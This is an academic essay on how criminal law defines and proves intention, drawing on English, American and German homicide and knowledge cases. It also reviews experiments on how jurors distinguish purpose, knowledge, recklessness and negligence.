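That left open how likely a defendant must have thought the harm was. Mrs Hyam started a fire that killed two children. At her murder trial, the judge said it was enough that she knew it was highly probable that the fire would cause death or serious injury. The House of Lords upheld her conviction in 1974 by three votes to two. Lord Steyn later pointed out in *R v Woollin* (House of Lords, 1998) that the three judges in the majority gave different reasons: one required high probability, another only probability, and the third a serious risk.

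The third judge, Lord Hailsham, denied that foreseeing a probable death is the same as intending it. Otherwise, he said, a surgeon who performs a very dangerous operation would intend to kill her patient. He held that Mrs Hyam intended instead to expose the people in the house to danger. She had checked that her former lover was not there and taken care not to wake anyone. Lord Bridge later objected that, under Lord Hailsham's approach, a driver who overtakes in a narrow lane and knowingly takes a serious risk of hitting a cyclist might also be a murderer.

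Moloney, a 22-year-old soldier, got drunk with his stepfather after a family party, and they competed to see who could load a shotgun faster. According to Moloney, he won, his stepfather dared him to pull the trigger, and he did so without aiming. The shot killed his stepfather from about six feet away. Everyone agreed that the two had been close, and Moloney said he had never imagined hurting anybody. The trial judge told the jury that people intend whatever they foresee will probably happen, whether they want it or not. After four hours the jurors asked the judge to clarify what intent meant, and they convicted Moloney of murder about an hour after he replied.

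The House of Lords reduced Moloney's murder conviction to manslaughter. Lord Bridge said the jury had only needed to decide whether Moloney realized, when he pulled the trigger, that the gun was pointing at his stepfather's head. If he did, he plainly intended to kill him, but if he may not have realized it, he was not guilty of murder. Jurors could have answered this without a definition of intention or an estimate of how confident Moloney was.

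Lord Bridge nevertheless offered guidance for other cases. He thought that courts could not define degrees of probability precisely enough to say that foresight above a certain level is intention. But he observed that in the decided cases, foresight was enough only when the foreseen probability of the consequence was "little short of overwhelming". He advised judges to leave the word "intention" unexplained in most trials. In the rare cases where jurors needed help, they should ask whether death or serious injury was a "natural consequence" of the act and whether the defendant had foreseen it as one.

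This advice soon caused trouble. Two striking miners pushed a concrete block off a bridge to stop a colleague from getting to work, and it killed the driver of his taxi. They said they meant only to block the road and frighten the colleague. A jury using the new questions convicted them of murder, but the higher courts overturned the convictions in *Hancock and Shankland* (1986) because the questions did not mention probability. In *R v Nedrick*, decided the same year, a man with a grudge had poured paraffin through a front door and started a fire that killed a child. The Court of Appeal said that when a defendant did not aim at death or serious injury, jurors may infer that he intended it only if they are sure that his actions were virtually certain to cause it and that he knew this.

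Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The judge used the virtual-certainty test on one day of his summing-up, but the next day he told jurors they could convict if Woollin had realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The jury convicted him of murder. The House of Lords substituted manslaughter because the phrase "substantial risk" blurred the line between intention and recklessness. Lord Steyn refused to assume that the jury would have convicted under the correct test.

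Woollin may well have had no thought definite enough to count as foreseeing either a substantial risk or a virtual certainty. If he had no definite belief, he was not a murderer under the correct test, and a jury that could not tell what he believed also had to acquit him of murder. A high threshold makes the jury's task easier because jurors need to decide only whether a defendant was practically sure. If he was not, they do not have to decide how likely he thought the harm was.

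### Foresight as evidence and foresight as intention

Lord Steyn wrote that, under the approved jury direction, a result foreseen as virtually certain "is an intended result". But the direction only bars jurors from finding intention without such foresight. They might therefore decide that a defendant foresaw death as virtually certain but did not intend it.

The Court of Appeal considered this possibility in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), which the LCCSA, an association of London criminal lawyers, has summarized. A group of young men robbed a student and later threw him off a bridge into a wide river, where he drowned. One of them testified that the student had told them he could not swim. The judge told the jurors that they could find an intention to kill proved if each defendant had appreciated that death was virtually certain. The Court of Appeal held that this went too far, because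 it treated foresight as intention when the law still treated it only as evidence of intention. But the judges upheld the convictions. They could not see how a jury could find that the attackers knew he was virtually certain to drown, and did not mean to save him, without also finding that they intended him to die. They also saw "very little to choose" between the two versions of the rule.

Duff had already asked what jurors are supposed to infer if foresight is only evidence of intention. They are not inferring desire, since the courts say a person can intend what he does not want. They cannot be inferring a belief that death is certain, because that belief is the evidence they start from. Lord Bridge's own example makes the question harder to answer, because it leaves no further state of mind to infer. A man fleeing pursuers boards a plane he knows is going to Manchester. Lord Bridge says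 the man intends to go there, although it is the last place he wants to be, because he is morally certain to arrive.

In 1989 a draft criminal code for England proposed that people cause a result intentionally if they either act in order to bring it about or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Jurors applying this definition could convict without deciding whether the defendant aimed at the death or merely expected it, but the conviction would not show which. Duff prefers to distinguish results that people intend from results that they bring about intentionally, and to decide separately which of these each offence should require. The courts already make a similar distinction for attempts. In 1975 the Court of Appeal held that an attempt requires a decision to bring the result about, and that foreseeing it as probable is not enough.

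### Helping the enemy to save a family

*R v Steane* (1947) seems to conflict with the idea that people intend whatever they know is certain to result from their acts. Steane, a British actor, was living in Germany when the Second World War began. He agreed to broadcast on German radio after the Gestapo beat him and threatened to send his wife and sons to a concentration camp. After the war, an English jury convicted him of doing acts likely to assist the enemy "with intent to assist the enemy". The Court of Criminal Appeal quashed the conviction because the evidence was consistent with an innocent intention to save his family. The judges said that if the evidence allows more than one view of a defendant's intent, the prosecution must prove the guilty one, and Lord Bridge later quoted this passage with approval.

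However, Steane could have intended to save his family by helping the enemy, just as the man in Lord Bridge's example escapes by going to Manchester. The court could have described his intention more narrowly, as satisfying the Gestapo, since his plan would have worked even if the broadcasts had not helped the Germans. But by that reasoning Mrs Hyam could say that she needed only to frighten Mrs Booth.

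In 1975 the House of Lords considered the case of Lynch, a Northern Irish driver who had taken members of the IRA to a place where they killed a policeman. He said they would have shot him if he had refused. The judges held that he could have helped intentionally even if he helped unwillingly. Ten years later, in *Gillick*, the House of Lords suggested that a doctor who prescribes contraceptives to a girl of fifteen may not intend to assist a man's offence of having sex with her, even if the doctor knows that the prescription will make the offence more likely. Duff doubts that the judges explained why Lynch intended to assist a crime and such a doctor does not.

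The legal setting explains the difference better than anything in the minds of Steane, Lynch and the doctor does. Lynch's judges were willing to let a jury consider duress, a defence for people who act under threats, so they could say he had intended to help without ruling out an acquittal. In Steane's case, the court acquitted him by describing his intention in a way that left out the help.

### Presumed intentions and excluded evidence

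David Sandstrom admitted killing a woman in Montana but denied doing so "purposely or knowingly", as the state's law on deliberate homicide required. The judge told jurors that the law "presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts". In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the United States Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because jurors might have thought the presumption was conclusive, or that Sandstrom had to disprove it. Either reading would have relieved the prosecution of its burden of proof. Montana argued that the jury might have found that he acted knowingly without relying on the presumption, but the Court said nobody could be sure of that.

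Jurors may still infer intentions from behaviour. Duff considers this common sense, because an obvious consequence is one that any normal person would foresee, so it is reasonable to expect someone who did not foresee it to explain why. Unlike a conclusive presumption, inference leaves room for such an explanation.

The Supreme Court let Montana achieve something similar by restricting the evidence. In *Montana v. Egelhoff* (1996), which Morse discusses, Egelhoff had spent a day drinking with two people. That night, officers found them in the front seat of a car, both shot in the head. Egelhoff was in the back with gunshot residue on his hands, and his blood alcohol was still 0.36 per cent more than an hour after his arrest. He argued that he had been too drunk to kill purposely or knowingly. A state law prevented the jury from considering his drunkenness, and the Supreme Court upheld his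 conviction.

Justice Ginsburg read the state law as redefining the crime, so that a drunken killer could be guilty without actual purpose or knowledge. Montana's supreme court had not read it that way. Morse thinks the precision of the shots suggests that Egelhoff acted purposely if he was conscious, but objects to a rule that would let a jury convict Egelhoff of a knowing killing even if he had known nothing. At Moloney's trial, by contrast, the judge told jurors to consider how much Moloney had drunk, but reminded them that "a drunken intent is still an intent".

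### Plans that depend on a condition

In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), two men stole cars at gunpoint. Federal law made this carjacking if they acted "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". One testified that they had planned to take the cars without hurting anyone, but that he would have used his gun if a driver had given him a "hard time". The Supreme Court had to decide whether an intention to harm someone only if necessary was enough.

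In Holloway v. United States (1999), seven of the nine Supreme Court justices held that a conditional intent could satisfy the federal carjacking statute. The prosecution had to prove that when the carjacker demanded or took the car, he intended to kill or seriously hurt the driver if necessary. An empty threat would not be enough. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that, in ordinary speech, people do not intend something they will do only if an event they hope to avoid happens.

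Under the majority's rule, a carjacker's guilt depends on what he had resolved to do if the driver refused. If he was bluffing, he lacked the required intent, even if the driver was just as frightened. Many robbers have probably decided before they set out whether they would shoot, but others may point a gun without having decided. If the driver hands over the keys at once, such a robber may never have to decide. Like the landlord who was still wavering, he has not formed the conditional intention that the law requires. But jurors may find it hard to believe that a robber with a loaded gun had not decided whether he would fire it.

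### Knowing, suspecting and being told

Courts sometimes accept wilful blindness, meaning deliberate avoidance of the truth, in place of knowledge. The Supreme Court set out a test for it in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil case. A Hong Kong company had bought a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB and copied almost everything except its appearance. It hired an American lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's. It then supplied copies to a business that sold them in the United States. SEB held a patent there and sued the company for inducing others to infringe it, which requires knowing that the sales would infringe a patent.

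The Court rejected the lower court's standard of deliberate indifference to a known risk because it was too close to recklessness. Under the Court's test, a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company met this test because it had copied a fryer bought abroad, which its chief executive knew would probably not carry an American patent marking, and had kept the copying from its own lawyer. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge.

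He was right about the psychology, since someone who avoids checking may have only a strong suspicion. But a suspicion and a decision not to confirm it are still real states of mind, and the Court's test refers to both. The test also relies on conduct that others can observe, such as withholding information from a lawyer, so a jury need not measure the suspicion exactly. The model code's high-probability rule for existing facts requires less, because a person can meet it without taking any steps to avoid the truth.

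In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court considered what an expert may say about a defendant's knowledge. Delilah Diaz drove into California from Mexico with 54 pounds of methamphetamine hidden in a car that she said belonged to her boyfriend. She denied knowing about the drugs. A federal agent testified as an expert that most couriers know they are carrying drugs. Federal rules bar experts from saying whether a defendant had the mental state required for the crime. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the agent had not broken this rule, because he had spoken about most couriers and not about Diaz. Justice Gorsuch dissented, arguing that such testimony helps the prosecution only because jurors learn from it what Diaz probably knew.

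The evidence was relevant, but it could not show whether Diaz herself knew about the drugs. Suppose, for example, that 95 in 100 couriers know what they are carrying. That would give jurors good reason to suspect Diaz, but if juries treated the figure as proof, they would convict five innocent people in every 100 couriers tried. Jurors also needed evidence about Diaz, such as how she behaved at the border and whether her story was believable.

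### When an intention must begin

One night in February 2016, two men raced their cars through the centre of Berlin, ignoring red lights. One of them entered a junction at about 160 kilometres an hour and hit a car that had a green light, killing its driver. Neither racer had set out to kill anyone, but under German law an intention to kill includes *dolus eventualis*, which means recognizing that someone may die and accepting it. A person who recognizes the danger but seriously trusts that nobody will die is only negligent.

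A Berlin court convicted both men of murder in 2017, but the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, overturned the verdicts in 2018. The trial judges had found that the racers accepted a possible death by the time they drove into the junction at the latest. But they had also found that the racers could no longer avoid the crash by then, so an intention formed at that moment could not have caused the death. The Federal Court also thought the trial judges had not properly explained why the men would accept a collision that might kill them too.

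At the second trial, the judges found that the driver who hit the car had accepted a possible death earlier, while he could still have braked, and that he thought the danger to himself was small. The Federal Court upheld his murder conviction in 2020. It overturned the other driver's conviction because the evidence did not show that the two men had jointly decided to accept a death. Another court later convicted that driver of attempted murder.

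The 2018 ruling applied the assumption that intentions cause actions, so an attitude that began a second too late could not make the driver a murderer, however callous it was. But the later conviction depended on a very fine judgment about the state of mind of a man who was driving extremely fast and probably thinking about winning. He may have known that a crash was possible without ever accepting it or trusting that it would not happen. The court inferred acceptance from how dangerous the driving was, but another court could have inferred reckless optimism from the same facts.

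The driver would probably not be guilty of murder in England, because a collision at the junction was far from virtually certain. Germany and England define intentional killing differently, so the facts about his mind could not by themselves make him a murderer, though there may still have been a fact about what he thought.

### Whether judges find intentions or moral blame

Some legal scholars think that courts often make a moral decision while claiming to identify an intention. In *Interpretive Construction in the Substantive Criminal Law* (1981), Mark Kelman argued that judges settle many cases by choosing how to describe the facts before they apply any rule. One such choice is what period of time to consider, which the legal definition of intention does not determine. A court that looks only at the moment when Egelhoff fired might find that he was too drunk to have the required state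 of mind, while a court that looks at the whole day would see that he chose to get drunk.

Alan Norrie argued that criminal law separates intention from motive to avoid difficult questions about why people break the law, but that judgments about motive still enter through loosely defined concepts of intention. Steane, for example, was saved by his reason for broadcasting. Nicola Lacey, in *A Clear Concept of Intention* (1993), doubted that ordinary language contains a single clear concept of intention for courts to adopt. On her view, this looseness leaves room for social and moral judgments that a neutral definition would appear to exclude.

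Duff describes a version of this criticism himself. Lord Hailsham wanted to convict Mrs Hyam of murder, along with an imaginary man who blows up an aircraft to collect the insurance on its cargo, but to acquit the surgeon and the reckless driver, so he needed an account of intention that produced those verdicts. Lord Bridge thought that no reasonable jury could have acquitted Mrs Hyam, but Duff points out that Lord Bridge's own account of intention implies that her conviction was wrong.

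Duff replies that a judge who begins with a firm view about a case may be responding to real features of it, and that a concept such as intention helps judges state those features and treat similar cases alike. This answers the claim that all such reasoning is invented after the fact, but it does not show that the concept of intention helps in this way in every case. It is hard to see, for example, what difference in intention separates Steane from Lynch.

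In several of the decisions, judges applied a rule about the defendant's state of mind even though it led to a result many people would dislike, which counts against the view that courts simply convict the people they condemn. Lord Steyn and his colleagues overturned the murder conviction of a man who had killed his baby. He also accepted that a terrorist whose bomb killed someone trying to defuse it might be acquitted of murder under the virtual-certainty test, though he could still face a life sentence for manslaughter. The Federal Court of Justice overturned the convictions in the notorious Berlin case because of when the defendants' intention began.

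The sceptics are therefore more persuasive about definitions than about findings of fact. Whether murder should include reckless killing is a moral question, much as where to set the voting age is a political one. But a voter's age is a fact wherever the limit is set, and so is whether Moloney realized where his gun was pointing. The comparison is weaker where a court changes the definition to suit a sympathetic defendant, or where the defendant's state of mind was too vague to either meet or fail the definition, as perhaps in Berlin. We can't tell from published judgments how often jurors bend the definition for a sympathetic defendant, because juries give no reasons.

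### A proposal to separate killing from injuring

In English law, an intention to cause serious injury is enough for murder, so jurors need not decide whether an attacker also meant to kill. Lord Steyn called this kind of murder a "species of constructive crime" because the intention does not match the harm.

The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, proposes in *Law of homicide* (2026) to divide murder into two degrees. Killing with an intention to kill would be first-degree murder, with a mandatory life sentence. Killing with an intention to cause serious injury would be second-degree murder, and the judge could impose a life sentence or a shorter one. Attempted murder would still require an intention to kill. The consultation closed on 30 September 2026, and the Commission expects to publish its final report in 2028.

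The change would make sentences reflect culpability more closely when an attacker's intention is clear. It would also require juries to decide more often whether an attacker meant to kill, including in sudden attacks where he had not decided that himself. If he intended only serious injury, he would be guilty of second-degree murder. Jurors would have to return the same verdict if they were unsure whether he meant to kill.

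## Experiments on jurors and judges: sorting and ranking states of mind

Juries give no reasons for their verdicts, so researchers have to run experiments to learn how people apply the levels of fault. They write short stories about someone who causes harm, vary what he was thinking, and ask people to identify his state of mind or choose a punishment. Jurors must be able to tell these states of mind apart to apply the Model Penal Code. The punishments people choose show whether the code's ranking matches ordinary ideas about blame.

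### Early studies that disagree

Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, describe the few experiments that came before their own. In 1992, Laurence Severance, Jane Goodman and Elizabeth Loftus tested 46 students at the University of Washington. One group first wrote its own definitions of criminal intent, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Another read the state's jury instructions, which follow the code, and a third did neither. All then read three stories, including one in which an angry football fan throws a bottle and flying glass cuts several people. Each story came with four explanations of what happened, one for each level of fault, and the students ranked the explanations by how much punishment each deserved. They reliably told apart only intent and negligence, and reading the jury instructions made no difference.

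A few years later, Paul Robinson and John Darley reported nearly the opposite. Their subjects, mostly neighbours, relatives and friends of law students, read six stories about sexual offences and damage to property. Each story had a faultless, a negligent, a reckless and a knowing version. They gave each version a penalty on a scale that ran up to death, and the penalties rose with the level of fault in all six stories.

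Shen and colleagues object that people who read every version of a story will notice what the experimenters changed, whereas jurors hear only one case. This is a good reason to doubt that real jurors would do as well as Robinson and Darley's subjects, but it does not explain why the two studies disagree, because the Washington students also saw all four versions. A more likely explanation is that the 46 students were split into three groups of about fifteen, too few to detect any but large differences. The stories also differed. Robinson and Darley's property cases concerned whether the man knew an existing fact, that the property belonged to someone else, while the bottle story concerned what the fan expected to happen.

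Justin Levinson later gave students at Harvard, Berkeley and Beijing University stories that left the wrongdoer's state of mind unclear. On average, the Chinese students chose more culpable states of mind than the Americans, and they were more likely to convict for attempted murder. In three of the four stories, neither group gave the answers expected under the code. But neither group was necessarily mistaken. When a story leaves a character's motives open, as with Anna Karenina, there may be no further fact about them.

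### A hundred and fifty stories about John

Shen and colleagues designed their own experiments to avoid showing anyone two versions of the same story. They invented thirty situations in which a man called John does something harmful or potentially harmful, and wrote five three-sentence versions of each, making 150 stories. In one situation, John is gardening and throws a small rock over the fence towards his neighbour's window. In another, he starts an avalanche that kills two skiers. Only the middle sentence changes between versions, so that John either acts in order to cause the harm, is practically certain that he will cause it, is aware of a substantial risk but ignores it, carelessly overlooks the risk, or causes the harm despite taking every care.

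The project involved 1,326 people from 47 American states. In each of the main experiments, every participant read thirty stories, one from each situation and six for each state of mind. In the sorting experiment, 201 people chose which of the code's definitions, shown on the screen, best matched John's state of mind. They classified 78 per cent of the purposeful stories correctly and 88 per cent of the blameless ones. They did much worse on the knowing stories (50 per cent), the negligent ones (48 per cent) and the reckless ones (40 per cent). Random guessing would get 20 per cent right, so these people understood part of the scheme. But in stories where John killed someone, they identified knowledge and recklessness only about half the time.

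These figures include only the 45 per cent of respondents who passed an attention check. The check was a question with a misleading headline and instructions in the small print to type "123" instead of ticking a box. Shen and colleagues say that including those who failed does not change the results sharply, and they ask which group real jurors resemble.

Before the experiments, nine professors of criminal law classified all 150 stories to check that the wording conveyed the intended states of mind. They chose the intended answer 84 per cent of the time, or more than 90 per cent with one professor excluded. The excluded professor must therefore have scored below 40 per cent, while the lay subjects averaged about 61. That professor may have misunderstood the task or interpreted the definitions differently. The other eight professors' scores show that trained readers can recognize the differences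 in wording, so badly written stories don't fully explain the lay subjects' mistakes.

In all these experiments, an answer counts as correct if it matches the state of mind the researchers gave John. The results therefore measure how well people apply a set of definitions, and give little evidence about whether real offenders have the states defined. Medieval doctors could have trained students to sort descriptions of patients very accurately by which of the four humours was in excess, although such an excess does not cause illness. Poor sorting would not show that the states are unreal either, since many people confuse viral and bacterial infections, both of which are real. Even an interpretationist would not settle what a person believes by polling readers who know one sentence about him. To find out whether knowledge and recklessness differ in the person who acts, researchers have to study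 that person, as a later brain-imaging experiment tried to do.

Other groups in the project rated how much John should be punished, from 0 (none) to 9 (extreme). Even without definitions, they punished purposeful harm most, negligent harm much less and blameless harm least, whether the harm was trivial or fatal. But they punished knowing and reckless harm almost equally, with average ratings of 4.9 and 4.8. The two ratings differed reliably in only six of the thirty situations, and in one of these people punished recklessness more. Thirty comparisons would produce one or two such differences by chance.

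Giving people the definitions did not help them separate knowledge from recklessness. In a group that read the definitions once at the start, punishment ratings averaged 5.4 for knowledge and 5.2 for recklessness, and keeping the definitions on screen did not clearly improve the results. People who rated John's blameworthiness instead of his punishment also failed to separate the two.

### How much the wording matters

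Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014), in *The Language of Mens Rea*, suspected that some of the confusion came from their own earlier wording. In their definition of recklessness, a person "consciously disregards" a risk, but a person who acts knowingly disregards an even greater one. In some of the reckless stories, the harm was also described as "very likely", which is close to practically certain. They tested simpler definitions, and then new descriptions of what John was thinking, on 1,613 new subjects.

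The table compares the 2011 sorting results with the results for the simpler definitions, which the researchers tried on the original 150 stories. The punishment ratings come from a separate group that saw the same simpler definitions.

| John's state of mind | Correct in 2011 | Correct with simpler definitions | Average punishment (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 78% | 81% | 5.7 |
| Knowledge | 50% | No significant change | 4.9 |
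| Recklessness | 40% | 47% | 4.8 |
| Negligence | 48% | 63% | 3.4 |
| Blameless | 88% | 78% | 1.4 |

The simpler definitions helped most with negligence, but people became worse at recognizing when John was blameless. For recklessness, changing the stories had a larger effect than simplifying the definitions. The researchers chose nine of the thirty situations and compared five ways of describing a reckless John, before and after revising them.

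| Original description | Correct | Revised description | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware of a substantial risk, but ignores it | 52% | Aware of a substantial risk | 65% |
| Realizes the harm is very likely, but acts anyway | 42% | Realizes there is some risk | 70% |
| Conscious of the likelihood, but doesn't care | 39% | Conscious of the real risk | 53% |
| Understands it could easily happen, but risks it | 54% | Understands it could easily happen | 52% |
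| Knows there is a good chance, but acts anyway | 39% | Recognizes there is a good chance | 56% |
| Average | 45% | | 59% |

The largest gain came from replacing "very likely" with "some risk". That gain came partly from moving John further from the boundary with knowledge, so it does not show that people got better at judging cases near it. Ginther and colleagues say they deliberately tested the lower limit of recklessness, and they defend the change by pointing out that a small chance of grave harm can be a substantial risk. The Colorado Supreme Court has given the example of pointing a revolver with one loaded chamber at someone and pulling the trigger, which carries at most a one in six chance of death. A scratched window is a much smaller harm, so "some risk" of causing one is harder to count as substantial.

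Rewording the reckless stories also made participants more accurate about knowledge and negligence, although the descriptions of those states had not changed. Participants may have been judging each story partly by comparison with the others they had read. Jurors at a trial hear only one case, which is a reason to expect them to do worse.

### How often recklessness looks like knowledge

The best average for recklessness, 59 per cent, means that people misclassified 41 per cent of the reckless stories. According to Ginther and colleagues, about 70 per cent of those mistakes consisted of choosing "knowing". The share of all answers that treated a reckless John as a knowing one is therefore

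0.41 × 0.70 = 0.287, or about 29 per cent.

The remaining 12 per cent or so were other mistakes. In a later essay, Owen Jones, Read Montague and Gideon Yaffe cite the 59 and 70 per cent figures but say that people mistook recklessness for knowledge 41 per cent of the time, which is the rate for mistakes of every kind. The correct figure, about 29 per cent, is still high. If twelve people answered at these rates, on average seven would choose recklessness, three or four would choose knowledge, and one or two would choose something else.

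The figure of 29 per cent is not an estimate of how often juries convict reckless defendants of knowing crimes. The researchers picked the nine situations partly because people in the 2011 study had sorted knowledge and recklessness relatively well in them, which probably lowered the figure. The stories also told people what John was thinking, which no witness can do for a jury. On the other hand, nobody in these experiments had to reach a unanimous verdict. Jurors also hear lawyers argue about the definitions and then discuss the case with one another, so the rest may correct a juror who has misread an instruction.

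In Colorado in 2011, the prison terms for knowing and reckless killings differed by at least ten years. A knowing killing carried a mandatory 16 to 48 years in prison, while a reckless killing carried two to six years, which the judge could replace with probation. Morris Hoffman, a Denver trial judge who worked on both studies, reports that murder juries there routinely receive instructions on ordinary recklessness as a lesser alternative, but rarely on the extreme recklessness that can count as murder.

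### Confusion or indifference

People might punish knowledge and recklessness alike because they cannot tell the two apart, or because they can but think them equally bad. Better jury instructions would help only in the first case.

Two studies compared how well people distinguish knowledge from recklessness with how severely they punish each. In 2011, Shen and colleagues had 150 people sort fifteen stories by state of mind and then choose punishments for fifteen others. Even the people who sorted at least three-quarters of the stories correctly did not punish knowledge significantly more than recklessness. In 2014, Ginther and colleagues used new descriptions that made people much better at recognizing recklessness, but the difference in punishment did not reliably change. People also did not give heavier punishments for the descriptions of recklessness that others most often mistook for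 knowledge. Ginther and colleagues conclude that people often do not see a clear moral distinction between the two states when someone causes harm.

This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence has gaps. The 2014 comparison of punishments covered only nine situations, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. People already punished knowledge slightly more than recklessness in those nine because of how the researchers had selected them. Some statistical models in the 2011 study also found a small but reliable difference across all thirty situations. The data are therefore better evidence for a small difference than for no difference.

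John's reasons may matter too, since he had no good reason for what he did in any of the culpable versions. A knowing and a reckless person may seem equally selfish when neither gains much, but quite different when both have something serious at stake, like the motorist whose brakes fail. The harm was also the same in all five versions of a situation, so people who think mainly about the result would tend to choose similar punishments. But they punished a blameless John far less, so they cannot have thought only about the result.

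In the 2014 ratings, purpose and knowledge differed by 0.8 points, knowledge and recklessness by 0.1, and recklessness and negligence by 1.4. People may not use a nine-point scale evenly, so these gaps are only a rough guide. But they suggest that people care much more about whether a person aimed at a harm, and whether he was aware that he might cause it, than about how likely he thought it was. Grades based on those two questions would fit these judgments better than the code does, and no one would have to decide where practical certainty begins.

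Shen and colleagues regard their results as largely favourable to the code, since people recognized and ranked purpose, negligence and blamelessness roughly as its drafters expected. To help jurors distinguish knowing from reckless conduct, they suggest saying that a person acts knowingly if he does not desire a harm but is willing to cause it to achieve something else. That wording would blur the line further, because a reckless person can also be willing to cause a harm he does not want. If better definitions fail, they would consider abolishing the distinction in homicide cases. They also give reasons for keeping it, including that it offers prosecutors and juries a compromise between acquittal and the graver charge. Such a compromise may be useful, but the verdict would then not depend on what the defendant believed. Opinion surveys cannot settle whether a knowing killer deserves more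 punishment than a reckless one, though they do show that many people would need persuading that he does.

### Inferring what John knew

Real jurors have to infer a defendant's state of mind from his actions and the circumstances. In *Decoding Guilty Minds*, Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2018) tested this with nine offences that depend on an existing fact, such as whether a buyer was under age, whether goods were stolen or whether a gun was loaded. They wrote four versions of each case and gave each participant one version of every case.

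In one case, John regularly visits a Mexican border town where his uncle is said to spend time with drug dealers. Customs officers later find cocaine in John's car. In the version meant to show knowledge, John looks inside the bag of drugs before putting it in his car. In the version meant to show awareness of a risk, his uncle pays him $100 to take a bag across the border and says with a wink that it is "just coffee". In the negligent version, the uncle hands him a gift-wrapped package and calls it a birthday present for a friend. In the blameless version, John does his best to avoid his uncle, who breaks into the car at night and hides the drugs under the spare tyre.

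The table shows which of the code's definitions people thought best described John in each type of story.

| What the story shows | Knowing | Reckless | Negligent | Blameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear knowledge | 81% | 12% | 6% | 1% |
| Awareness of a risk | 28% | 40% | 30% | 2% |
| Careless unawareness | 8% | 28% | 53% | 11% |
| No fault | 3% | 4% | 20% | 74% |

People did well at the two ends of the scale. The middle rows do not show error rates, because the researchers accepted several answers as plausible. After hearing his uncle's joke about coffee, John might be sure that he is carrying drugs, suspect it, or take the remark at face value. The story does not settle which, so people who disagreed about him could all have been reasoning sensibly. With a real courier, there may be a fact about what he believed that would show some of them to be wrong.

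When the evidence was weak, people tended to assume more awareness. Of those who did not call the careless John negligent, about three-quarters chose recklessness or knowledge, and the rest chose blamelessness. This tendency could harm innocent defendants, though the experiment asked which state best described John, not whether the evidence proved it beyond reasonable doubt. A juror might think a courier like Diaz probably knew about the drugs in her car and still vote to acquit her.

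In another experiment, Ginther and colleagues gave people a simplified statute that said nothing about states of mind and asked whether John was guilty. For all but two of the nine offences, about four in five people convicted him when he had strong reasons for suspicion. About two in three convicted him even in the negligent version. The conviction rate rose most steeply between the blameless and the negligent versions, so people were not just applying the words of the statute. Most required some fault, but far less than the knowledge that legislatures usually require for such crimes.

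The researchers also tested instructions that told people which state of mind the law required, and describe the "puzzling impotency" of the one on knowledge. If jurors understand that a courier only had suspicions, but disagree with the legislature and think suspicion is blameworthy enough to convict him, a clearer definition of knowledge will not change their minds.

### Side effects and the severity of harm

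A further difficulty is that people seem to call bad results "intentional" more readily than good ones. The philosopher Joshua Knobe showed this in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), for which he told 78 people in a New York park one of two versions of a story. In the first, the chairman of a company learns that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. He says that he does not care about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. Of the people who heard this version, 82 per cent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. The second version replaced "harm" with "help", and only 23 per cent of those who heard it said that he helped the environment intentionally. A large replication project, Many Labs 2, found the same asymmetry in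 2018.

The chairman has the same aim and the same indifference in both stories, and he expects the side effect equally. If "intentionally" described only his state of mind, people's answers should match. One explanation is that people first blame the chairman for the harm and then call it intentional. If so, the finding of intention could not help justify the blame.

Duff's view offers a more charitable explanation: people can bring about a result intentionally without intending it, if it gave them a strong reason not to act. Harm to the environment gives the chairman such a reason, but a benefit does not. Most people's answers would then be consistent and would not imply that the chairman aimed at the harm. Jurors could still go wrong if a judge asked whether a defendant acted "intentionally" and meant the code's narrower sense, which requires a conscious object.

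This explanation fits less well when the risk is small. Ginther and colleagues (2014) describe an experiment by Pamela Mueller, Lawrence Solan and John Darley about an employer whose workman is electrocuted during an emergency repair. The researchers varied how likely the employer thought the accident was. Even when he put the chance at 3 per cent, 35 per cent of people said he had acted intentionally. They would be wrong under every legal definition of intention discussed so far, except perhaps the German one. People were much less willing to call the injury intentional if the employer did not know how it would happen, but it made no difference whether he knew which of his workers would be hurt.

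Legal training does not seem to remove the effect. In *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects* (2017), Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde gave similar stories to professional judges. The judges were also influenced by whether a side effect was good or bad, and they were more willing to call a harm intentional when it was more serious. Duff's distinction could accommodate some of this, since a graver harm is a stronger reason not to act. But a court deciding whether a defendant had a particular aim or belief should not reach a different answer merely because the harm was worse.

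The severity of a harm can sometimes be legitimate evidence of a person's state of mind. A driver who expects to kill someone has more reason to brake than one who expects to dent a bumper, so his failure to brake may reveal more about his attitude. But severity is evidence of this kind only when the harm was expected. If a push that would normally cause a bruise happens to kill someone, the death is no further evidence of what the attacker had in mind. Jurors in a murder trial always know that the victim died, and in such a case they would have to set the death aside when deciding what the attacker meant to do.

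## Experiments on self-knowledge: whether people know their own intentions

A defendant, unlike the jurors, did not have to infer his own intention when he acted. So if he sincerely says that he never meant to hurt anyone, it can seem that nobody else could know better.

### Three claims of privilege

People who say that we have privileged access to our own intentions may be claiming different things. One claim is infallibility, that a person cannot be wrong about what he intends. Another is that he has a special method of knowing his intentions that nobody else can use. A more modest claim is default trust, that others should accept his sincere word about his intentions unless they have good reason to doubt it.

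Knowledge of one's own posture shows that one of these claims can be true while another is false. A man can tell with his eyes shut whether his legs are crossed, and nobody else can find out that way. Others rightly take his word for it, but he may be wrong if an anaesthetic has numbed his legs. Default trust does not require the speaker to have a special method of knowing. Friends may trust a woman's word about what her husband will decide because she has usually been right.

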